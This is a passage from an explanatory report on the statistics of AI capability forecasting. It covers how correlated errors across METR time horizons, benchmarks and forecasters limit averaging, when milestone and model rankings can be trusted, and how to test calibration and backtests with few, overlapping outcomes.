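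Forecasters can reduce the correlation by finding other kinds of evidence, as the AI Futures Project has tried to do. In August 2026 it added two methods to the one based on time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

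All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and "somewhat encouraging". That seems about right, because revenue and engineers' speed are different data from METR's task results, so the agreement is stronger evidence than if all three methods had used the same data. But the methods still overlap. Kokotajlo's figure for current uplift draws partly on another METR study, and he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on the doubling time. All three methods are also used to set the same quantity, the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, within one larger model. If that model is wrong about how fast effective compute grows, all three dates shift in the same direction.

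In August, the three forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. METR's report on Anthropic then changed everyone's forecasts. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which must replace a company's researchers and not just its coders, to arrive in 2027. Forecasters who see the same strong evidence should converge, but their agreement is not additional evidence that the forecast is right.

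### Why a count of sources is not a correlation

Costa's audit, which covers 62 AI systems and the public record up to 12 August 2026, illustrates how concentrated the evidence is. Of its 71 quantitative measurements, 52 came from a single programme, METR's time horizons, and the other 19 came from 15 sources.

Costa summarises this with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, which economists use to measure market concentration. METR's share of 73% contributes 0.536 and the other sources together contribute 0.006, for a total of 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, so the record is as concentrated as one with 1.85 equally represented sources.

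The effective number of forecasts would be 1.85 if all errors from the same source were identical and errors from different sources were unrelated. Costa claims only that shared tasks, protocols and model-fitting choices can correlate the errors. If errors had a correlation of 0.5 within each source and none between sources, the 71 measurements would count as 3.6 independent ones. If errors were identical within each source and had a correlation of 0.3 between sources, the measurements would count as 1.5.

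The count also depends on what the auditor treats as one measurement. METR's 52 measurements appear to be a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 AIs, both calculated from the same fitted curve. Counting each AI once would raise the figure from 1.85 to about 2.9 without any new evidence.

Costa also calls the record an audit sample, not a census, and chose the systems partly to study how capability relates to training compute, so METR's share could be smaller in a full list of AI evaluations. A more lasting problem, according to Costa, is that too few other groups track the same AIs over time to estimate METR's particular bias. Without a second long-running series of measurements, the size of b in METR's results is largely a matter of judgement.

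### Why correlated scores are not correlated errors

Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, from academic questions to tasks that resemble paid professional work. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

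Much of this agreement may reflect the passing of time. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Newer models do better at both mathematics and programming, so the two sets of scores rise together even if being unusually good at one is unrelated to being good at the other. If release date explained half of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, and nothing else linked them, their correlation would be 0.5.

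Zhu tried to separate the two effects. The main factor behind the 12 benchmarks followed release date fairly closely (R² = 0.505). Removing the part of each score that release date predicts cut this factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Still, a dominant factor remained after the adjustment, which suggests that some models are generally better than others of the same age. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size instead reduced the mean correlation between test items from 0.64 to 0.48.

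Benchmarks can also agree because they test models in similar ways. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Two multiple-choice tests might agree partly because some models are good at multiple choice.

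But even with all of this removed, the correlation between scores can differ greatly from the correlation between forecast errors. Suppose two benchmarks each rise by ten points a year, apart from small, unrelated fluctuations. Over several years their scores are almost perfectly correlated, but a forecaster who knows both trends makes errors that consist only of the fluctuations, so the errors are uncorrelated. Errors can also be correlated across benchmarks that rank models quite differently. For example, a forecaster who expects a much better model in March, when it actually arrives in September, will overestimate June scores on every benchmark.

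Date-adjusted scores come closer to what a forecaster needs, because a deviation from the trend resembles a forecast error. However, analysts fit the trend to the whole record, including scores that a forecaster would have had to predict. The deviations therefore leave out errors in the trend's slope, which are the largest shared error for distant thresholds.

High correlations between benchmarks justify combining them into one index, but they also mean that the index isn't an independent check on those benchmarks. Zhu found only a little separate information in the individual benchmarks. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on professional tasks, and a three-factor representation explained 81%.

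### Error correlations that researchers have measured

Measuring how forecast errors correlate requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Few long-range AI forecasts have resolved, so the best measurements come from forecasts about other subjects.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet had a correlation of 0.82, and the two pairs with Gemini 1.5 Pro had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, so averaging them cannot remove that bias.

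The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as suspect. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

A more serious problem is that part of the correlation comes from luck. If two models both correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −70 points although neither made a mistake. The Brier score of Metaculus's human forecasters on the same questions, 0.084, puts a rough upper limit on this effect. The variance of the models' errors was about 0.16, so outcomes that even the human crowd couldn't foresee account for at most about half of it, and alone they would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The rest of the 0.77 correlation suggests that the models share mistakes or gaps in knowledge.

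Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, avoided the problem of luck by using questions with fixed numerical answers. They collected 2.5 million rough estimates of quantities from 15 fairly small models and split the errors much as in the model above, into an overall bias, an error common to all answers to a question, and a remainder. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers if they came from one model and about 1.7 if they came from different ones. Using thirty copies of a model instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7%, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have reduced it by 74 to 79%.

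After the models had debated for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had shrunk by 93%, but the error common to the team was almost unchanged. Anyone judging by the spread would have concluded that the answers had become far more reliable.

The closest parallel to AI forecasting may be COVID-19 forecasting, in which dozens of teams predicted US case numbers from much the same public data. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among a selection of these models. At that correlation, 28 models are equivalent to about 1.6 models with independent errors.

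The formula also predicts how much averaging should reduce error. The median model's error was 87% of the error from repeating the latest figure. Averaging 28 equally good models with a correlation of 0.60 should reduce that to about 68%, and the official combined forecast's error was 66%. The match is partly luck, because the models weren't equally good and the two figures cover overlapping but different periods. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, the combined forecast's error would have been about 16%.

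The combined forecast was barely better than the best single model, at 67%. It was still the sensible choice, since nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

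## When a ranking can be trusted despite shared error

Correlated error limits how much averaging can improve a forecast of one date, but it can make the order of two milestones easier to predict. If a forecaster's doubling time is too long, two milestones that depend on it equally will both arrive earlier than forecast by the same number of months, so their order doesn't change.

### How shared error cancels

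When two cases have the same bias and respond equally to a shared error, subtracting one error from the other leaves only the part that belongs to each forecast alone. If both errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, then

Variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Suppose a forecaster expects milestone A nine months before milestone B, and each date has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 12 months. The last column of the table gives the pairwise ordering probability, the probability that A comes first, assuming the forecaster has no other evidence about the gap.

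| Correlation | Error in the average of the two dates | Error in the gap | Probability that A comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 months | 17.0 months | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 10.4 months | 12.0 months | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 11.4 months | 7.6 months | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 11.8 months | 3.8 months | 0.99 |

As the correlation rises, the forecaster knows less about when the pair will arrive and more about which will arrive first.

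The table keeps each date's total error at 12 months, so at a higher correlation more of that error is shared and cancels when the dates are compared. At a correlation of 0.8, each date's own error is 5.4 months. If own errors stay at that size, adding shared error doesn't make the ranking more reliable, and A comes first with probability 0.88 whether the shared error is zero or ten years. An analyst judging how far to trust a ranking should therefore look at the errors that the cases don't share.

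The same cancellation makes benchmark comparisons more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. The second model may have had easier questions, but if both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is stronger evidence that the second model is better. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the gap between two models that score around 50% must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

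Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually about equal to the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 by the formula above. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that the gain in precision depends on the models tending to get the same questions wrong.

### Where the cancellation fails

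Many cases respond unequally to a shared error. With loadings λ, in months, and own-error variances τ² as before, cases A and B have

Variance of the difference = (λ_A − λ_B)² + τ_A² + τ_B²

Suppose a dangerous capability is ten doublings of the time horizon away. Work on a defence takes 23 months and can't start until AIs are good enough to help, which is two doublings away. If the horizon doubles every four months, the defence arrives after 31 months and the capability after 40. If it doubles every 2.5 months, the capability arrives after 25 months and the defence after 28. The order reverses because faster progress brings the capability forward by 15 months and the defence by only three.

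If the doubling time has a standard error of one month, the loadings are 10 months for the capability and 2 months for the defence. With an own error of five months on each date, the defence comes first with probability 0.80. If the loadings were equal, the probability would be 0.90. With loadings of 10 and 2 but no own errors, the two dates would be perfectly correlated, yet the probability would be only 0.87. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable order unless the cases also respond to the shared error by similar amounts.

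Trends with different slopes can also cross. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times ranging from about three months for competition mathematics to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If one domain has the longer horizon but another is growing faster, the second catches up after

log₂(ratio of the horizons) / (1/D_fast − 1/D_slow)

months, where D is each domain's doubling time. Computer-use horizons, for example, were about 50 times shorter than software horizons in early 2025, a gap of 5.6 doublings, and both were growing at similar rates. If software horizons double every four months and computer-use horizons every three, the lines cross after 68 months. With doubling times of six and two months, they cross after 17.

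The ranking of these two domains in 2025 could be trusted because the gap was large. A ranking several years ahead depends mostly on the difference between two growth rates, and METR warns that its result for any single benchmark is noisy. An error in measuring one domain's growth rate doesn't cancel out when the two are compared, because it affects only that domain.

An input can also favour a whole group of cases. Benchmark trends, for example, favour tasks that a computer can score, because companies can train their models on such tasks. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that agents can't yet do such research autonomously, but notes that automating AI research may not require open-ended research skills.

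Suppose a forecaster applies one benchmark trend to three milestones with checkable answers and three that require open-ended judgement. If the trend places all three open-ended milestones 18 months too early, the error doesn't affect the six comparisons within the groups, but it biases all nine comparisons between them in the same direction. Adding more checkable tasks would make the trend more precise without reducing this bias.

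### Ordering probabilities and rank intervals

A simulation can show how much confidence an order deserves when some errors cancel and others don't:

1. Draw one value for each shared input, such as the doubling time, and use it for every case that depends on that input.
2. Draw each case's own error separately.
3. Calculate all the dates and rank the cases.
4. Repeat this perhaps 10,000 times.

The pairwise ordering probability of two cases is the share of draws in which the first comes before the second. A case's rank interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its ranks across draws.

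An easy mistake in the first step is to draw a new doubling time for each case, which treats a shared error as several independent ones. We can see the effect by adding a second capability to the earlier example, one that is twelve doublings, or 48 months, away and also has its own error of five months.

| Forecast order | One doubling time per draw | A separate doubling time for each case |
|---|---|---|
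| Defence before first capability | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| First capability before second | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Defence before second capability | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The mistake matters most for the two capabilities, because their loadings of 10 and 12 months are large and nearly equal.

All three milestones arrive in the forecast order with probability 0.68, which is lower than any of the correct pairwise probabilities. The first capability comes first with probability 0.18, second with 0.70 and third with 0.12, so its 95% rank interval covers all three places. An analyst who reported only that interval would omit the fairly strong evidence about the order of each pair.

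These probabilities depend on the error distributions that the analyst chooses. Where the cases have measured scores, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods and Academic Achievement*, offer an alternative: a confidence set that contains a case's true rank with at least a stated probability, such as 95%, in large samples. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that calculates it:

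1. Estimate every score, the variance of its error and the covariances between errors. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so shared error cancels here.
2. Simulate errors with these variances and covariances. In each simulation, find the largest error in any difference between the chosen case and another, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors is the multiplier c.
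3. For each difference, calculate an interval of c standard errors on either side of the estimate.
4. Count the cases that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse, meaning that their intervals exclude zero.

If two of ten models are clearly better than the chosen one and five are clearly worse, the chosen model ranks between third and fifth. To cover every model's rank at once, the analyst uses the largest error across all pairs in step 2, which widens the range of possible ranks for each model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same approach to language models, whose ranks can change with the type of prompt.

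In long lists of similar cases, the set of plausible ranks for each case is often very wide. Mogstad and colleagues found that rankings of countries by school achievement were fairly robust, but rankings of small US neighbourhoods by social mobility were not. A Seattle-area housing programme helped families move to neighbourhoods it had classed in the top third. All but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could plausibly have belonged in that third, according to BFI's *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2022), a University of Chicago research brief.

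Rank confidence sets account only for the errors that the analyst includes in the variances and covariances. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 combinations as independent observations gave every model its own rank. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the average scores stayed the same, but the intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth.

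Resampling the wordings instead of the subjects made little difference to the ranks. A forecaster predicting which model will lead on a new benchmark should therefore pay more attention to variation between subjects than to the large number of answers.

### Leaving out one input at a time

An analyst can also remove one input, such as a benchmark or a trend estimate, recalculate everything that depends on it, and rank the cases again. Repeating this for each input shows which comparisons depend on a single input. If several inputs might share a flaw, such as benchmark contamination, the analyst should also remove them together, because removing only one leaves the flaw in the others.

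*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether possible contamination affected the model ranking from a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. Ten anchor benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and Zhu flagged six of them as possibly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. Removing all six left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders.

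The spacing between models changed far more than their order. Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast AI prices had fallen for a given level of capability. Under two of three ways of handling measurement error, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the part of the fall due to rising capability. Under the third, the change was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A stable order is therefore not evidence that the estimated rate is stable, so the check has to repeat the calculation behind the claim being tested.

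A ranking can also pass every such check and still be wrong if all the inputs share a flaw. For example, leaving out automatically scored benchmarks one at a time can't show whether the ranking would hold for work that only people can judge.

### The October 2026 study of agent leaderboards

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tests how well leaderboards rank AI agents. Its main dataset contains 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. The same model with different reasoning settings counts as different models. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, scientific computing and customer service.

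They used a statistical model to split the variation in success into parts due to the model, scaffold, benchmark and task, and to combinations of these. For one benchmark with n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a))

Here σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. The variance σ²_IM comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, σ²_MA from models working unusually well or badly with particular scaffolds, and σ²_e from everything else. Reliability is 1 if measured differences between models reflect only lasting differences, and 0 if they reflect none. Task difficulty and general scaffold quality don't appear because they shift all models' scores equally and so cancel when models are compared.

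The rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, depending on the benchmark, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. A company choosing a complete agent can therefore rely on a leaderboard even when it gives a forecaster little information about which underlying model is better.

More tasks don't always help, because they shrink only the terms divided by n_i and leave σ²_MA/n_a unchanged. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks and two scaffolds, unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. By the formula, σ²_MA is about 11 times σ²_M, so even with unlimited tasks, a reliability of 0.75 would require about 33 scaffolds. This scaffold estimate is rough, because two scaffolds provide little evidence about how much scaffolds vary. Unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.10 on any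 of the nine benchmarks.

Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would help much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because each model's unusual strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks would partly average out.

Hardy and colleagues tested how stable the ranks were by repeatedly drawing a random subset of tasks from each benchmark and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from all tasks.

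| Tasks per benchmark | Average rank correlation with full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 64% | 7.2 places |
| 15 | 0.93 | 83% | 4.1 places |
| 30 | 0.98 | 99% | 2.4 places |

Even with a rank correlation of 0.93, the average model moved four places. The test varied only the tasks, so it leaves out uncertainty from scaffolds and benchmarks. When the researchers included those, the rank intervals were wide, and for many neighbouring models the probability that one ranked above the other was near 50%. This is partly because leading models have similar abilities, which makes them hard to rank on any benchmark.

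Leaving out any one model barely changed the share of variation attributed to each source. Removing CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, reduced reliability more than removing any other benchmark, so the leaderboard's ability to separate models depends heavily on that one benchmark.

Hardy and colleagues also calculated the reliability of the scores themselves, counting shifts common to all models as error. It was lower than the ranking reliability on every benchmark and close to zero on several. A forecast based on those scores of when models will cross a threshold would include the shared errors that cancel out in the ranking.

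### Why a few cases prove little

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability against four outside benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Their estimates had an average τ of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. But three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

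The six models in the comparison can be ranked in 720 orders, so a ranking can be partly right by chance. The simple average had a τ of 0.33, and 169 of the 720 orders (23%) score at least that high. The researchers' own estimates had a τ of 0.87, which only six orders match or beat. That is good evidence of some skill, but it doesn't show that their method is better than the simple average. On all four benchmarks, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods included zero.

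Five milestones can be ordered in 120 ways. One order is perfect, four have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the actual order, and three have a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who orders the milestones at random therefore has an 8 in 120, or 1 in 15, chance of reaching at least 0.8. If 15 forecasters guess independently, we should expect one of them to do this well.

Seventeen models can be too few to measure a moderate correlation. Lee and colleagues compared 17 models' accuracy on simulated vaccination programmes with their accuracy on ForecastBench, a test that uses real events. The rank correlation was 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.88.

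Random guessing is also too easy a standard when part of the order is known in advance. If three of the five milestones are week-long, month-long and year-long tasks at the same success rate, they must arrive in that order. That leaves only 20 of the 120 orders, so someone who knows nothing else has a 5% chance of a perfect ranking. Similarly, a forecaster who ranks models by release date may do well without knowing anything else. A fair test compares the forecast with a simple rule of this kind, on the pairs that the two rank differently.

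## Testing calibration when outcomes are few and correlated

A forecaster who puts milestones in the right order can still give them the wrong dates, or intervals that are too narrow. The standard tests for such errors work best with hundreds of independent outcomes. Forecasts of AI capabilities usually have a few dozen outcomes at most, and many of those share causes.

### The standard checks

The simplest check compares the share of outcomes that fall inside a set of intervals, called their coverage, with the intervals' stated probability. *QuantSightBench* (2026) did this for AI models that forecast numerical quantities, and no model's 90% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 31% wider to reach 90% coverage,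 and DeepSeek's about 89% wider.

Coverage doesn't show where in the forecast distribution an outcome falls. To find this, the analyst computes each outcome's percentile, which statisticians call its probability integral transform (PIT). If a forecast gave a 30% chance to scores below 60 and the score is 60, the outcome is at the 30th percentile. For calibrated forecasts, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100, so their histogram is roughly flat. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) describes the typical departures from a flat histogram. A U shape means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a peak in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased.

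*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, warns that forecasters need to choose the number of histogram bars carefully when the test set is small. With 20 outcomes and ten bars, even a perfect forecaster should expect about one empty bar, so four or five bars are more sensible.

The mean signed error (the average of forecast minus outcome) gives the size of the level bias in points or months, which the histogram doesn't.

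Proper scoring rules combine accuracy and confidence in one number. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecaster gave to what happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for an outcome y is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the outcome. The second corrects for the spread of the forecast, so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the distribution they believe in. A lower CRPS is better. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, point out that both scores assess calibration together with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are.

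### Calibrated forecasts that say little

Sharpness matters because a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 outcomes, each normally distributed around a different mean with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knew every mean. Another forecaster ignored the means and gave the same broad distribution every time. Both had flat percentile histograms, although the second forecaster's intervals were 41% wider. The ideal forecaster had the better expected CRPS, 0.56 compared with 0.80.

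A third forecaster chose at random among three faulty methods. One was half a unit too high, another was half a unit too low, and the third was centred correctly but 30% too wide. The histogram was again almost flat, because the faults cancelled. A forecaster who is too optimistic about mathematics benchmarks and too pessimistic about software ones could pass in the same way, so testing the two groups separately is worthwhile when there are enough outcomes.

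Calibration can favour the less useful forecast. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a papal election with 100 candidates. A forecaster who gives each candidate a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the favourites wins. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the candidates given a 10% chance won and none of those given 0.5% did. But the informed forecaster's Brier score is 14% lower, and a lower score is better.

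The apparent miscalibration comes from treating one election as 100 separate tests. The informed forecaster gave a 50% chance that one of the five would win, and a single election can't show that this was wrong.

### What correlation does to a coverage test

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for twenty benchmark scores at the end of a year, and only ten scores fall inside their intervals. A calibrated forecaster would average 16 such hits. If hits are independent, the standard deviation of their number is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 1.8. Ten hits is then 3.4 standard deviations below the average, and a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 400 chance of getting ten or fewer.

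If every pair of hits has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times as large. The standard deviation rises to 5.8, so ten hits are only 1.0 standard deviation below the expected number.

Hits are usually less correlated than the forecast errors that determine them, because a moderate shared error moves all the outcomes in the same direction but pushes only some of them out of their intervals. The table assumes normally distributed errors and correctly centred intervals.

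| Correlation between errors | Correlation between hits | Standard deviation of the number of hits | Ten hits are too few by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.4 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 0.83 | 0.5 | 5.8 | 1.0 standard deviation |

A correlation of 0.5 between hits is therefore a severe case, though a plausible one when all the forecasts depend on the same trend.

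Standard deviations are only a rough guide here, because correlation makes very good and very bad years more common. In a common statistical model, the beta-binomial, the chance of a hit varies from year to year around its average. With an average of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, a calibrated forecaster gets ten or fewer hits out of twenty in 18% of years and all twenty in 47%.

A year with many hits is also weak evidence of calibration. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's "80%" intervals contain only 60% of outcomes. In the same model, this forecaster gets at least 16 hits in 43% of years, compared with 70% for the calibrated forecaster. Such a year therefore favours calibration by only 1.6 to 1. If the hits were independent, it would favour calibration by about 12 to 1.

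Adding more benchmarks from the same year hardly improves the test. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty hits give as much information about coverage as 1.9 independent hits, and a hundred from the same year would give as much as 2.0. A second year with twenty more intervals would double the information, provided its errors were unrelated to the first year's.

### Backtests from several starting dates

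Backtests can add more years of outcomes without waiting for new ones. The analyst chooses several past starting dates, fits the trend at each one using only the data then available, and compares the forecasts with what followed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, includes a simple backtest with one starting date. It fits METR's time-horizon trend to frontier models released before coding agents took off and compares the forecast with later models.

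The intervals come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. Outcomes could therefore fall outside them even if the trend were right. Because the forecasts share a single starting point, one change in the pace of progress can also push nearly all the errors in the same direction.

Forecasts overlap when their starting dates are closer together than the period each one covers. If a forecaster predicts a year ahead every quarter, consecutive forecasts share nine months of events. Bröcker shows that the percentiles of ideal forecasts made L steps ahead are independent when they are at least L steps apart, but can depend on each other when they are closer. In this example, L is four quarters. If each quarter contributes an equal, independent part of the yearly error, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75,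 0.5 and 0.25. Twelve successive forecasts then estimate the average error about as precisely as 3.3 independent ones.

If errors more than a year apart still tend to be in the same direction, the overlap doesn't explain the correlation, and the forecaster is probably failing to learn from earlier misses.

Forecasts for different benchmarks also share errors when they resolve on the same date. To account for this, one can simply average the errors within each date and treat the averages as the data. Suppose forecasts for five benchmarks have average errors of −10, +2, −8 and −4 points on four dates, with a standard deviation of 5 points within each date. The overall average is −5. Treating all twenty errors as independent gives a 95% interval of −8.1 to −1.9 points, which suggests a clear bias. Using the four averages gives an interval of −13.4 to +3.4 points, which includes zero.

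Errors can also persist within a benchmark family, for example if every mathematics forecast is too low. The analyst can then calculate the variance of the average error once with errors grouped by date and once with them grouped by family, add the two results, and subtract the variance calculated without grouping. With four dates and a few families, this estimate is still rough.

### Frozen data and leaked answers

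A backtest needs the data as they stood at each starting date. When METR re-estimated time horizons on its larger task suite, GPT-5's rose by 55%. A forecast that was exactly right for the old suite would look 4.4 months too slow if scored against the new figure, assuming a doubling time of seven months. Paleka and colleagues mention the same problem in finance, where the energy company Enron restated several years of earnings and many databases no longer show the original figures.

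Costa therefore recommends that analysts specify the benchmark version and testing setup for each forecast and include a frozen backtest protocol. If the benchmark later changes, they can score the forecast on the old version and report the result on the new one separately.

Sometimes the old version of a benchmark stops producing results. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable on that suite, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR in leaving them out of the fitted trend. Leaving them out of the outcomes too would bias a backtest by removing the fastest progress, which would make forecasts of slow progress look better.

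Forecasts of arrival dates can wrongly look too cautious when they are tested only on milestones that have already arrived. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 gave ten milestones a median date of December 2026, and five have arrived by then. Half arrived by the median date, which is the best possible result on this measure. But an analyst who leaves out the five that haven't arrived will find that all the others arrived before their medians.

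Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem they call logical leakage, in which the answer can be deduced from the fact that the question has already resolved. If an analyst in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes couldn't have been known until 2026. They found this in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test. In December 2026, asking whether an AI milestone would arrive by that month meets this standard, but asking when it would arrive doesn't.

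Information can leak in less obvious ways when the forecaster is an AI model. GPT-4o's stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it the cutoff was November, it gave the date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. It might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a visit. Search tools can also leak information. One search restricted to January to September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize.

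Analysts can't set aside what they know about the outcomes when they build a backtest. An analyst working in 2026, for example, knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and may choose a curve that bends there. Only forecasts registered before the outcomes fully avoid this problem.

Wrongly recorded outcomes distort the scores too. If the scorer records 5% of yes-or-no outcomes wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Paleka and colleagues' formula implies that forecasters get the best expected logarithmic score by keeping their forecasts between 9% and 91%. Forecasters who are nearly certain of an outcome can then expect a better score if they understate their confidence.

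### Choosing the trend line that fitted best

An analyst could easily try three starting years, four curves, three groups of models and two success rates, which makes 72 trend lines. The one with the best backtest may have done well by chance.

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how large this effect can be for investment strategies. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If an analyst tries ten worthless strategies on a year of data, the best one has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, although its true ratio is zero. With five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of about 1. These figures assume that the strategies are independent. Trend lines fitted to the same models are much more alike, so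 72 of them offer fewer chances for a lucky result than 72 independent ones would.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), they propose a way to estimate how often the apparent winner does worse than the median on new data. An analyst could adapt it to trend lines:

1. List every trend line tried and record its forecast error from each starting date.
2. Divide the starting dates into two equal halves in every possible way. Eight dates give 70 divisions.
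3. For each division, choose the line with the smallest error on the first half and find its rank on the second.
4. Calculate the share of divisions in which the chosen line ranks below the median.

A share near 50% means that choosing the best past performer was no better than choosing at random. The list in the first step must be complete, because leaving out failures makes the search look smaller than it was. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a study of trading strategies discovered by language models, requires a ledger of every trial for this reason.

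The divisions reuse the same few starting dates, so a low share is weak evidence. A low share also can't show that a line will keep working after the trend changes.

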